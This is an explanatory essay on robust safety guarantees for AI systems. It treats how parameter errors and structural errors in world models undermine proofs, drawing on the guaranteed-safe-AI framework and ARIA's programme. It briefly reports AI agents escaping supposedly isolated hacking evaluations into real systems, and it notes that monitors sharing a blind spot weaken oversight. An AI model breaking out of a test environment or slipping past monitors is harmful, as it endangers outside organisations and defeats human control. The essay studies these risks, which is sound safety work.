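# Parameter Error and Structural Error in World Models Used for Robust Safety Guarantees

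## What a robust safety guarantee claims

A robust safety guarantee is a mathematical statement that a system will keep harm below some limit in every possible world within a stated range. Control engineers have long sought such statements for aircraft, drones and medical devices. More recently, some AI researchers have proposed requiring developers of advanced AI systems to supply them too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of proposals "guaranteed safe AI" and defined it.

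The case for robust safety guarantees begins with the limits of testing. Red-teamers, who attack a system on purpose to find its faults, can show that a fault exists, but not that none remain. Similarly, if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver having to step in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, provided that conditions stay the same. Human drivers may change those conditions, for instance by driving more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them. A guarantee based on an explicit model also depends on assumptions, but they are written down, so a regulator can dispute them.

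### Policy, world model, specification, verifier

The vocabulary comes from control theory and reinforcement learning. A *state* is a situation that the model represents as distinct from others. An *action* is anything the AI system can output, such as a steering command, a line of code, or an order to a laboratory. An *observation* is the information the system receives, which is usually less than the whole state. A *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose its next action based on its observations and actions so far.

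One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is an agent that screens genetic sequences before a laboratory synthesises them. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes, or which probabilities of them, are acceptable. Here it requires the agent to reject sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen or toxin. The *world model* is a mathematical description of what may happen after each action, and here it has to relate molecular structure to disease. The *verifier* is the procedure that proves or bounds how far the policy meets the specification relative to the world model. For a given sequence, it would establish that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit.

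Without a world model, the verifier could check only claims about inputs and outputs, such as that the agent refuses every sequence on a blacklist. Proving a claim about outcomes, such as that nobody falls ill, requires a model of the path from molecule to illness. How much detail the model needs depends on the specification and the setting, so it need not be complete. But Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, to overapproximate them, which means allowing for more than can really happen. This requirement is demanding because nobody can check it by looking at the model alone.

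Unlike the reward function in ordinary reinforcement learning, a specification must be something a system can satisfy completely, after which it has nothing further to optimize. The acceptable level of risk is a social choice, and Dalrymple and colleagues think collective deliberation should ideally settle it.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10, with ad hoc testing near the bottom. At level 9 the verifier gives a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of failure is no higher than the stated one. At level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read. The paper counts only levels 8 to 10 as strong. Even a level 10 proof that failure has probability zero holds only relative to the world model.

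### Definition B.1

An appendix to the paper puts all this into symbols. It starts from a set $A$ of actions, a set $S$ of world states and a set $O$ of observations. Write $\Delta(X)$ for the set of all probability distributions over $X$, and $\mathcal{P}(X)$ for the set of all subsets of $X$. Then:

- A policy is a function $\pi : (O \times A)^* \times O \to \Delta(A)$. It takes the sequence of past observations and actions, plus the latest observation, and returns a distribution over the next action.
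- A world model is a function $m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$. For each state and action it returns a *set* of probability distributions over observations and next states.
- A safety specification is a function $\psi : \Pi \times M \to [0,1]$, where $\Pi$ is the set of all policies and $M$ the set of all world models. It gives each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1.
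- A verifier $V_\psi : \Pi \times M \to \mathcal{P}([0,1])$ is an algorithm that computes or estimates $\psi(\pi, m)$.

A guaranteed safe AI system consists of these four parts, and the verifier's output must fall within some permissible range. If $\psi$ gives the probability of harm, the range might be everything below one in a million.

The world model is unusual because it returns a set of distributions for each state and action, whereas most probabilistic models return a single distribution. A footnote to the definition allows both a single distribution, as a special case, and a credal set, which is explained below. One reason to use sets is human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both interpretable and highly accurate, so they suggest that the world model specify a set of possible behaviours for each person and that the verifier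 check the specification against all of them. Definition B.1 does not specify how $\psi$ turns a set of distributions into one number. The natural choice for a robust guarantee is the worst case, which is the highest probability of harm that the sets allow.

Definition B.1 fixes the sets $S$, $A$ and $O$ in advance. Every distribution that $m$ returns is over $O \times S$, so widening the sets of distributions never adds a situation that the modeller left out of $S$. The next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include whatever matters about the past. The definition does not specify which variables influence which others, or by what mechanism. The people or AI systems who build a particular model decide that.

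### Sets of probabilities

Sometimes the evidence does not justify any single probability. This is usually called *Knightian uncertainty*. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) uses the standard illustration, an urn devised by Daniel Ellsberg, as its opening example. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. The probability of red is 1/3, while the probabilities of green and blue may each lie anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Most people would rather bet on red than on green or blue. No single distribution justifies that preference, because green and blue would each need a probability below 1/3, but their probabilities must add up to 2/3.

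A *credal set* represents this state of knowledge. It is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, all of them plausible and none privileged. Convex means that any mixture of two members is itself a member. Closed means that the set includes its own boundary, so that in a finite problem like the urn the smallest and largest values exist. For a quantity $f$ and a credal set $C$, the *lower expectation* is the smallest expected value of $f$ under any distribution in $C$, and the *upper expectation* is the largest:

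$$\underline{E}[f] = \min_{P \in C} E_P[f], \qquad \overline{E}[f] = \max_{P \in C} E_P[f].$$

The lower and upper probabilities of an event are the lower and upper expectations of $f$, where $f$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Suppose the probability $p$ that a valve jams during a shift is known only to lie between 0 and 1/4. The loss is 20 units for a shift with a jam and 4 for a shift without one. The expected loss is $20p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 16p$, so the lower expectation is 4 and the upper expectation is 8. The operator can also replace the valve, which fixes the loss at 7. An operator who assumes the midpoint, $p = 1/8$, expects a loss of 6 from the old valve and keeps it, while one who judges by the worst case compares 8 with 7 and replaces it.

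The same calculation works over several steps. In a second example from Liell-Cock and Staton, a robot must move from a starting point to a middle point and then to a goal. It makes two moves, each of which succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and a failed move leaves it where it was. It reaches the goal with probability at least 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and at most 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The lower bound of 0.36 is a simple example of a robust guarantee.

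The range also depends on whether two unknown probabilities must be equal. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two boxes to draw from. With unknown odds, the first box yields red or green and the second yields red or blue. If the probability of red is the same in both boxes, green and blue are equally likely, and a bet that wins 1 on green and loses 1 on blue has an expected value of zero. If the two probabilities can vary independently, the expected value can be anything from −1/2 to 1/2. Both descriptions are credal sets over the same three colours, but the second set is larger, so the guarantee drawn from it is weaker.

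An *uncertainty set* is any set of models or distributions over which someone takes the worst case. Examples include a credal set and a list of three competing simulators. Engineers often build an uncertainty set by starting from a *nominal model*, their single best estimate, and including every model within some distance of it.

### The guarantee as a conditional

Let $U$ be the uncertainty set, $H$ the harm that the specification is meant to limit, and $P_m^\pi(H)$ the probability of that harm when the system follows policy $\pi$ in world $m$. The verifier proves

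$$\text{for every } m \in U: \quad P_m^\pi(H) \le \delta .$$

For the true world $m^*$ it follows that

$$\text{if } m^* \in U, \text{ then } P_{m^*}^\pi(H) \le \delta .$$

The first line is a mathematical conditional, which a proof can settle. Whether the true world belongs to $U$ is a claim about the world, and it can't be established by work within the model. If that claim is false, the conditional is still true but doesn't limit how often harm occurs, so harm may be rare or common. In the valve example, if the true probability of a jam is 1/2, the expected loss is 12, even though the proof that it cannot exceed 8 for any world in $U$ is correct.

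Widening $U$ makes the guarantee's "if" condition easier to satisfy but makes its bound less informative. If $p$ can be anywhere between 0 and 1, the upper expectation is 20, the cost of a jam, so the guarantee no longer distinguishes a good valve from a bad one.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough, and they give three answers. The first is that a world model can and should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens as the model becomes less reliable. They sketch a formula for errors with a known probability per step, but this approach works only for errors that somebody thought to include. The second is that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans with high reliability would itself show that accurate world models are possible. That may well be right, but such a system could have an accurate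 model without human auditors having one they understand. The third is that every strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and a world model merely makes them explicit. This is a fair comparison with other strategies, but it doesn't ensure that the true world is in the set of possibilities the model covers.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple and colleagues group several research agendas under the name guaranteed safe AI. One is Dalrymple's own, which the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British state funder of high-risk research, backs through a £59m programme. The programme's founding thesis dates from February 2024, three months before the paper on guaranteed safe AI. The revised version, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that models the real-world consequences of another AI system's behaviour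 and lets it operate only within agreed limits. The programme had three technical areas: a language and proof checker for world models and specifications; machine learning to write the models and train verifiable controllers; and applications such as balancing an electricity grid.

Dalrymple wanted Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty in one framework from the start, because some spaces of possibilities come with no probability measure, or even a natural way to define a uniform one. The thesis suggested using convex sets of subprobability distributions (distributions whose total may fall short of 1), and noted that earlier AI safety work on the theory now known as infra-Bayesianism had used much the same structure. A workshop for the programme raised the problem that the standard way of composing such sets is not commutative, so the order in which a modeller combines two independent parts can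 change the result. Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, solved this by naming each unknown choice, so that the model records which unknowns are shared.

In the thesis, Dalrymple also looked for applications that were "known in principle", where the main difficulty was the number of interacting parts rather than a lack of solid scientific consensus or good enough measurements. This is a sensible way to choose a first demonstration, but it excludes the fields in which a modeller is most likely to have the structure wrong.

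In late 2025 ARIA stopped the programme's machine-learning area while it was still selecting a team, and put its effort into a broader toolkit for mathematical assurance. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought many of the abilities the programme had meant to develop would arrive without it. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Nora Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, and eight cybersecurity projects are receiving £22m.

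In May 2026, Ammann set out a new plan in version 2.0 of the *Safeguarded AI* thesis. The plan moves £18m from machine learning to the toolkit, and it replaces the goal of a timely international consensus around gatekeepers with that of making society more resilient. It keeps the theoretical aim of a framework that "hosts both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty". The programme's initial focus is cybersecurity, and it is due to end in late 2027.

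Software suits this kind of proof because people wrote the system that the model describes. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which formally verified components, including the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attack, including aboard a manned helicopter. Even for software, however, the model can be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They cite work on Rowhammer, a technique in which repeatedly and rapidly accessing one row of memory flips bits in neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes memory changes only when the program writes to it does not cover that attack.

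Ammann places climate modelling, epidemiology and macroeconomics further out. She writes that these fields have "uncertain causal structure" and may need richer representations of uncertainty, with verification checking for consistency instead of correctness. Consistency is a weaker aim because two models can both fit all the evidence so far and still predict different effects from the same intervention.

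## How structural error differs from parameter error

Two models that fit the same evidence may differ only in their parameter values, or they may differ in what they contain. If only the parameter values are wrong, widening their ranges in the uncertainty set can bring the true world inside it. If the model lacks something the true world contains, wider ranges may not help.

A *model family* is the set of models that a modeller can reach by changing the numbers in a fixed set of equations. Write it as $\mathcal{M} = \{m_\theta : \theta \in \Theta\}$, where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers and $\Theta$ for every value they could sensibly take. Let $\hat\theta$ be the modeller's estimate and $m^*$ the true world, as before. Then the model contains:

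- a *parameter error* if $m^* = m_{\theta_0}$ for some $\theta_0 \in \Theta$, but $\hat\theta \neq \theta_0$;
- a *structural error* if $m^* \neq m_\theta$ for every $\theta \in \Theta$.

Two models count as equal here if they assign the same probabilities to outcomes under every policy, so a difference that could never affect outcomes is not an error. Suppose the uncertainty set $U$ holds every $m_\theta$ with $\theta$ in some interval around $\hat\theta$. A wide enough interval puts $m^*$ in $U$ if the error is only in the parameters, but no interval does if the error is structural, because every $m_\theta$ belongs to $\mathcal{M}$ and $m^*$ does not. Statisticians call the structural case *misspecification*. The opposite assumption, that the truth is among the models considered, is *realizability*.

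In *Modelplasticity and Abductive Decision Making*, Mukhopadhyay (2022) gives the example of a physicist who expects measurements to follow an exponential distribution, whose curve falls steadily. But one measurement in ten comes from a separate cluster around the value 25. Changing the parameter makes the curve fall faster or more slowly, but never gives it a bump. Mukhopadhyay describes uncertainty about parameters as a search through finitely many dimensions, for which Bayesian inference works well, and uncertainty about the shape of the model as an infinite-dimensional search with no established general theory.

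### Four kinds of structural error

Take again the valve that may jam during a shift. Its model could be structurally wrong in at least four ways:

- A *missing variable* is a quantity that affects the outcome but does not appear in the model. The valve jams more often in cold weather, and the model leaves out temperature.
- A *wrong causal link* is an influence that the model omits, invents or points the wrong way. The modeller notices that vibration and jamming go together, and takes vibration to be the cause. In fact a sticking valve makes the pipe vibrate, so damping the pipe prevents nothing.
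- An *unmodelled mechanism* is a process that changes how the variables in the model act on one another. The model includes pressure and gives each extra unit the same effect on the risk, but above a certain pressure the seal deforms and the risk climbs steeply.
- A *missing outcome* is something that can happen but for which the model has no state. The valve can burst. If the only outcomes are "jam" and "no jam", their probabilities add up to 1 whatever the modeller chooses, which leaves nothing for a burst.

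Kinds of structural error can overlap. A missing variable that influences two others also makes them look causally linked when they aren't, which is known as confounding. The Rowhammer attack on computer memory exploits an unmodelled mechanism, the electrical disturbance between neighbouring rows of memory cells. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during hacking evaluations that the developers had wrongly assumed were isolated from real systems. Their assumption left out a causal link from the agents to the world outside the test.

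Random noise averages out over many measurements, whereas a structural error biases predictions in the same direction whenever the same conditions recur. Even a correct model of a fair coin can't predict the next toss, but it gets the long-run share of heads right. The description of the noise can itself contain a structural error. For example, a modeller may use a bell curve when extreme values are far more common than any bell curve allows.

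A wrong specification is also different from a structural error in the world model. Suppose the agent that screens genetic sequences has a perfect world model, but its specification covers only human disease. It could approve a sequence for a crop pathogen even though the model correctly predicts the blight. Improving the model would not fix this, because the fault is in what people chose to forbid. However, a specification can't forbid an outcome for which the model has no state, so an outcome missing from the model is usually missing from the specification too.

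### The objection from larger families

A critic could say that every structural error is a parameter error in a larger family of models. Leaving temperature out of the valve model gives the same predictions as including it with a coefficient of zero, so on this view the modeller chose the wrong value for that coefficient.

*Distributionally Robust Portfolio Maximisation and Marginal Utility Pricing* (Obłój and Wiesel, 2021) studies investors who have an imperfect model of the market. It uses terms from the economists Lars Hansen and Massimo Marinacci, in which *ambiguity* is uncertainty about which model in a given class is right and *misspecification* is uncertainty about the class itself. Obłój and Wiesel grant that the distinction "may appear artificial", since a large enough infinite-dimensional class turns misspecification into ambiguity. They keep it because it is useful, and add that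 ambiguity about parameters will rarely capture the uncertainty a modeller faces.

The American nuclear test Castle Bravo shows what can happen when physicists fix a number at zero in their calculations. On 1 March 1954, they exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. They had predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15. About 40% of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-6, which produces tritium, a fusion fuel, when it absorbs a neutron. The designers treated the other 60%, lithium-7, as inert. But fast neutrons split lithium-7 as well, into tritium, helium and another neutron, so the bomb had much more fuel than they had calculated. Fallout reached inhabited atolls and a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone.

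The critic can fairly call this a parameter error, since the physicists in effect set the rate of one reaction to zero when it was positive. But that description would not have helped anyone who relied on the forecast. The range of 4 to 8 megatons could reflect only uncertainty in the quantities the physicists had left open. Doubling its width, to 2 to 10 megatons, would still have left the true yield outside.

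An error is structural only relative to some family of models. For a robust guarantee, the relevant family is the one the modeller wrote down, because the proof covers "every $m \in U$" and no other model. If the true model belongs only to a larger family that nobody used, the proof does not cover it.

The objection does point to a useful remedy, but it works only for mechanisms that someone has already thought of. Anyone who suspects a mechanism can add it to the model and give its strength a range that starts at zero. A physicist who doubted that lithium-7 was inert could have done this, which would have widened the forecast.

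The set of all probability distributions over a fixed list of outcomes contains every possible truth about those outcomes, so a modeller who starts with this set has nothing to name beyond the outcomes themselves. But a set this large makes the guarantee empty, just as letting the valve's jamming probability run from 0 to 1 did, and it still leaves out any outcome missing from the list. Mukhopadhyay's method for repairing models also cannot add missing outcomes. It multiplies the original density $f_0(x)$ by a correction $d(x)$ learned from data, which can add a bump to the exponential curve. The product is zero wherever $f_0(x)$ is zero, so the method has to assume that the original model already allows for everything that can happen.

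### Why more data does not help

More data of the right kind brings a mistaken parameter estimate closer to the truth, but if the model's structure is wrong, more data can make the modeller more certain of something false.

Suppose that $y$ is the damage to a component under load $x$, and that the true relation is $y = x^2$. An engineer assumes that damage is proportional to load, $y = \theta x$, and tests the component at loads spread evenly between 0 and 1. For simplicity, the measurements are exact. With enough of them, the least-squares estimate settles on the $\theta$ that minimises the average squared misfit,

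$$\int_0^1 (x^2 - \theta x)^2\,dx = \frac{1}{5} - \frac{\theta}{2} + \frac{\theta^2}{3}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\theta = 3/4$. The remaining misfit is 0.0125, whose square root is about 0.11. An engineer who trusts the straight line will take this for measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.11, although there is no noise.

The usual 95% interval for $\theta$ runs from about 0.71 to 0.79 after 100 measurements, and from about 0.746 to 0.754 after 10,000. At a load of 2, the model predicts damage of 1.5, while the true damage is 4. If a verifier took the worst case over the narrower interval, it would correctly prove that damage at that load is at most 1.51 in every world in the set. Covering the true value of 4 would require a slope of 2, which predicts damage of 2 at a load of 1, where the engineer has measured 1. The data therefore seem to rule out the only slope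 that would have given enough protection.

In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over parameter values, and updates it on the data to get a *posterior*. If the model is correct, the posterior closes in on the true value as data accumulate. Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that when the truth lies outside the model, under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set he called the *asymptotic carrier*. This set depends on the model, the prior and the real distribution of the data, and it may contain more than one point.

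The points in question are those that come closest to the truth in a specific sense. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of a model $P_\theta$ from the true distribution $P_0$ is

$$D(P_0 \,\|\, P_\theta) = E_{P_0}\!\left[\log \frac{p_0(y)}{p_\theta(y)}\right],$$

where $p_0$ and $p_\theta$ are the two densities. It measures how much less probable the data are under the model than under the truth, on average and on a logarithmic scale. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that even in infinite-dimensional models the posterior concentrates near the points, among those the prior allows, that minimise this divergence. So a very flexible model still converges to the wrong place if the truth is outside it. With normally distributed noise of fixed size, minimising the divergence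 is the same as minimising the squared misfit, which is why the engineer's estimate ends up at 0.75.

The posterior may never converge, even to a wrong answer. Suppose a modeller is sure that a coin lands heads either 1/4 or 3/4 of the time, but the coin is fair. Both values are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 10,000 tosses, an unremarkable surplus of 100 heads would give odds of $3^{100}$ to one in favour of 3/4. With enough further tosses, tails will outnumber heads and the modeller will become just as certain of 1/4. Berk also gave an example in which the posterior never converges.

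The speed of convergence does not reveal structural error. According to *Inference for misspecified models*, the estimate's random error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of observations $n$ grows, whether or not the model family contains the truth, and only the value the estimate converges to differs.

Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem if all of them are wrong. José Bernardo and Adrian Smith, in their textbook *Bayesian Theory* (1994), distinguish a *closed* setting, in which one of the models on the analyst's list is true, from an *open* one, in which none is and the analyst can't write down a full alternative. (They also describe an intermediate case, in which the analyst has a complete model that is too unwieldy to use.) In a closed setting, a posterior probability of 99% means that a model is 99% likely to be true, whereas in an open setting it means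 only that the model fits much better than its rivals.

The engineer could, for example, compare the straight line with the theory that damage is the same at every load. The best constant has an average squared misfit of 0.089, about seven times that of the line. A few dozen measurements would bring the line's posterior probability close to 1, but the line would still predict 1.5 where the true damage is 4. A robust guarantee assumes that its uncertainty set contains the true model.

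Structural error can also distort estimates of physical quantities. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) gives an example in which researchers estimate gravity by watching a ball fall for one second, using a computer model that leaves out air resistance. The true acceleration in their simulated world is 10 metres per second squared, but the best-fitting value is 7.41. Someone who saw only this result might mistake the problem for parameter error and look for better measurements of gravity, when the cause is the missing air resistance.

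### Adding a term for the model's own error

One response is to include the error in the equations. Kennedy and O’Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a framework that the textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity* describes as canonical. Let $\zeta(x)$ be the real system's output at input $x$, and $\eta(x, \theta)$ the computer model's. Each observation is then

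$$z_i = \zeta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i = \eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is noise and $\delta(x)$ is the *model discrepancy*, the gap between reality and the model at its true parameter values. Since nobody knows $\delta$, Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a prior of its own, a *Gaussian process* with mean zero. This is a probability distribution over whole functions, in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly normal and nearby inputs usually have similar values.

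A recent review, *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026), recommends such a term when the gaps between the data and the fitted model form a smooth or correlated pattern. The engineer's line would show such a pattern, because it is too high at every load below 0.75 and too low at every load above. The review adds that the term helps prevent structural errors from biasing the parameter estimates. How well this works depends heavily on what the analyst already knows about the discrepancy.

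*Learning about Physical Parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014) uses an imaginary machine that turns effort $x$ into work $y$ as its test case. The model is $y = \beta x$, where $\beta$ is the machine's efficiency without losses and has a true value of 0.65. The machine loses some work to friction, and more as the effort rises, so its actual output is $0.65x/(1 + 0.05x)$. At an effort of 4, it does about 2.17 units of work, while the model with the true $\beta$ predicts 2.6.

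In a lecture on the experiment, O’Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, first showed what happens to an analyst who ignores the discrepancy. These are the estimates of $\beta$ for different numbers of measurements and ranges of effort, with the spread of the posterior in brackets:

| Measurements | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
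| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

The machine's efficiency is a single number, but the estimate of it depends on where the analyst measures. In the last column, the estimate from 91 measurements is about 17 times the spread away from the true value. In the first column, an uncertainty set that extends twice the spread on either side of the estimate runs from 0.42 to 0.68 with 11 measurements, so it includes the true efficiency of 0.65. With unlimited data, the set shrinks to the single value 0.605 and no longer includes the true efficiency.

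O'Hagan's other example is closer to a safety problem. An object in a hot medium heats up and then cools as the medium cools, and the analyst wants to know its highest temperature. The true value is 12.17 units, but the model has the wrong formula for cooling. With 91 measurements between times 0.4 and 4, a period that includes the peak, the estimate is 11.85 with a spread of 0.08. The analyst underestimates the peak by four times the spread, without extrapolating.

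Adding a discrepancy term to the simple machine helps only partly. If the prior specifies only that the discrepancy is a smooth function around zero, the posterior for $\beta$ becomes much wider and no longer converges on a wrong value as data accumulate, but it still misses the true value of 0.65. *Physical Parameter Calibration* reports mean estimates of 0.535 with 31 measurements and 0.533 with 61. Both are further from the true value than the slope of the best-fitting straight line over the same range of efforts, which is 0.566.

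The data can't separate the model from its error, because for any $\theta$, the discrepancy $\delta(x) = \zeta(x) - \eta(x, \theta)$ makes the sum of model and discrepancy match reality perfectly. Unlimited observations would reveal $\zeta(x)$ throughout the range of the data, but not how much of it is due to $\theta$ and how much to $\delta$, so that split depends on the prior. *General Bayesian L² calibration of mathematical models* (2021) points out that even the parameter value the method targets depends on the analyst's choice of covariance function, which sets how similar the Gaussian process's values are at different inputs.

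Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then used a more informative prior, in which the discrepancy and its slope are zero at zero effort and the discrepancy is falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. Physically, this means that losses start at zero and grow with effort. The mean estimates rose to 0.641 with 31 measurements and 0.638 with 61.

*Physical Parameter Calibration* reached a similar result by constraining the average discrepancy instead of giving the discrepancy a detailed prior. Requiring the discrepancy to average zero over the whole range gave an estimate of 0.574. Requiring this only at low efforts, where friction matters least, gave 0.629. Specifying the exact total discrepancy gave 0.650, but the researchers knew that total only because they had invented the machine. In both studies, knowledge about the missing friction improved the estimate, and more data could not replace that knowledge.

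Prediction worked better than estimation, at least within the range of the data. With measurements at efforts up to 4, even the vague prior gave good predictions at an effort of 1.5, and more data improved them. At an effort of 6, more data did not help, and predictions got worse further out. With no information about the discrepancy far from the data, the Gaussian process returns to its mean of zero, so the prediction is again that of the original, faulty model. To extrapolate, an analyst would need good prior knowledge of the discrepancy in unmeasured conditions, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

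Those conditions may matter most for a guarantee about an AI system, since a new system may take actions that no earlier data cover. The discrepancy term also corrects only quantities that the model already contains. For example, it can adjust how much work the machine is predicted to do at a given effort, but it can't add the possibility that the machine catches fire.

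## Hidden variables and the standard uncertainty sets

A plant has two cooling pumps, either of which can do the job alone. Its engineers know only that each pump fails during a shift with probability between 0.01 and 0.03. If they assume the failures are independent, they can multiply the two upper limits and certify that the probability of both pumps failing in the same shift is at most 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009.

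In truth, both pumps draw oil from one tank, which the model leaves out. The oil is contaminated in 2% of shifts, and contamination raises each pump's failure probability from 0.01 to 0.5. Over all shifts, each pump fails with probability

$$0.98 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.0198.$$

This is inside the interval, so the records of either pump look normal. But the probability that both fail is

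$$0.98 \times 0.01^2 + 0.02 \times 0.5^2 \approx 0.0051,$$

which is more than five times the certified limit.

The state of the oil is a *hidden variable*, a missing variable that the system also cannot observe. Hidden variables are especially damaging to safety cases that rely on backups. A third pump of the same kind would cut the certified bound by a factor of 33, to 0.000027, but only halve the true risk, to 0.0025. Developers who use several AI monitors to watch one agent have the same problem if the monitors share a blind spot.

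### Boxes and ellipsoids

The simplest uncertainty set is a *box*, which gives each parameter its own interval. For the pumps, it is the square of all pairs $(p_1, p_2)$ with both rates between 0.01 and 0.03. Some engineers prefer an *ellipsoid*, which cuts off the corners of the box, because they consider it unlikely that several estimates are at their extremes at once. Replacing the pumps' square with the largest circle that fits inside it lowers the certified bound from 0.0009 to 0.00073, which is further from the true value.

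Neither set contains the true world, because each point in them is a pair of rates that assumes independence. Widening the box can still make the bound high enough. An upper limit of 0.0714 for each pump would raise the bound to 0.0051, but 0.0714 is 3.6 times the recorded rate, so nobody would have a reason to choose it.

Economists have begun to use sets of this kind. In *Structural models for policy-making* (2022), Eisenhauer, Gabler and colleagues re-estimated a well-known model of young men's schooling and careers to predict how a college tuition subsidy would change years of schooling. They considered every parameter value that a statistical test could not reject, not only the best estimate. They knew of no earlier applied work with such models that reported how uncertain its policy predictions were.

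Eisenhauer and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented policies whose benefits are $e^\theta$ and $29.08 - 3\theta$. At the best estimate, $\theta = 3$, both yield about 20. If $\theta$ can be anywhere from 1.76 to 4.23, the worst cases are 5.8 and 16.4, so a cautious policymaker picks the second policy. This is useful advice if the two formulas are right. They acknowledge that economic models are often misspecified, but the same equations hold in every world in their uncertainty set.

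### Rectangular sets

A *Markov decision process* is a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. In a *robust* Markov decision process, the modeller replaces each of those probability distributions with a set of distributions and judges a policy by its worst case. Satia and Lave published the first paper on the subject in 1973, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026). A simple version lets every transition probability differ from its estimate by at most $\epsilon$.

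Such a set already covers some structural errors, because it bounds the probabilities directly instead of through a formula. The valve whose seal deforms above a certain pressure is an example. If pressure is part of the state, a set with a large enough $\epsilon$ includes the steep rise in jams at high pressure, even if the modeller expected jams to rise linearly with pressure.

$U_{s,a}$ is the set of distributions that the modeller considers possible for the next state, given state $s$ and action $a$. The uncertainty set is *rectangular* if it contains every combination of one member from each $U_{s,a}$. The worst case in one state then does not restrict the worst case in another. A weaker version, *s-rectangularity*, allows links between actions in the same state but not between states. The robot in the first section, whose two moves each succeeded with probability at least 0.6, had a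 rectangular set.

Two papers from 2005, Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed how to compute the worst case over rectangular sets one step at a time. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that without rectangularity, the general problem is strongly NP-hard even for convex sets, which means that no known algorithm solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

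World models as Dalrymple and colleagues define them give a rectangular uncertainty set if the verifier takes the worst case afresh at every step.

### When a rectangular set covers a hidden variable

Researchers adopted rectangularity mainly to make the computation feasible, but it also extends the guarantee to many hidden variables without anyone having to specify them.

Let $h$ be a history, meaning all the states and actions so far, and let $s$ be its last state. Suppose the next state depends on $s$, the action $a$ and a hidden variable $z$, and that the policy bases its actions only on the observed history. The true probability of the next state $s'$ is then

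$$q^*(s' \mid h, a) = \sum_z P(z \mid h)\, p(s' \mid s, a, z).$$

This is an average over the possible values of the hidden variable $z$, weighted by how likely each value is given that history. The history matters because it contains evidence about $z$.

Now let harm mean reaching a bad state within $T$ steps, and let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$. The verifier computes a bound $V_k(s)$ for each state and each number $k$ of remaining steps. It sets $V_k(s) = 1$ if $s$ is bad and $V_0(s) = 0$ if it is not. For the other states and for $k \ge 1$,

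$$V_k(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \max_{q \in U_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} q(s')\, V_{k-1}(s').$$

The true probability of harm from the starting state $s_0$ is at most $V_T(s_0)$ if $q^*(\cdot \mid h, a)$ lies in $U_{s,a}$ for every history $h$ that can occur and every action $a$ the policy may then take.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, harm has either happened or not, so $V_0$ is exact. Suppose the bound holds with $k-1$ steps left, whatever the history. With $k$ steps left, the true probability of harm is an average of the probabilities one step later, weighted by $\pi$ and $q^*$. Each of those probabilities is at most $V_{k-1}(s')$. Since $q^*$ is one of the distributions in $U_{s,a}$, the average cannot exceed the maximum over that set, so it is at most $V_k(s)$.

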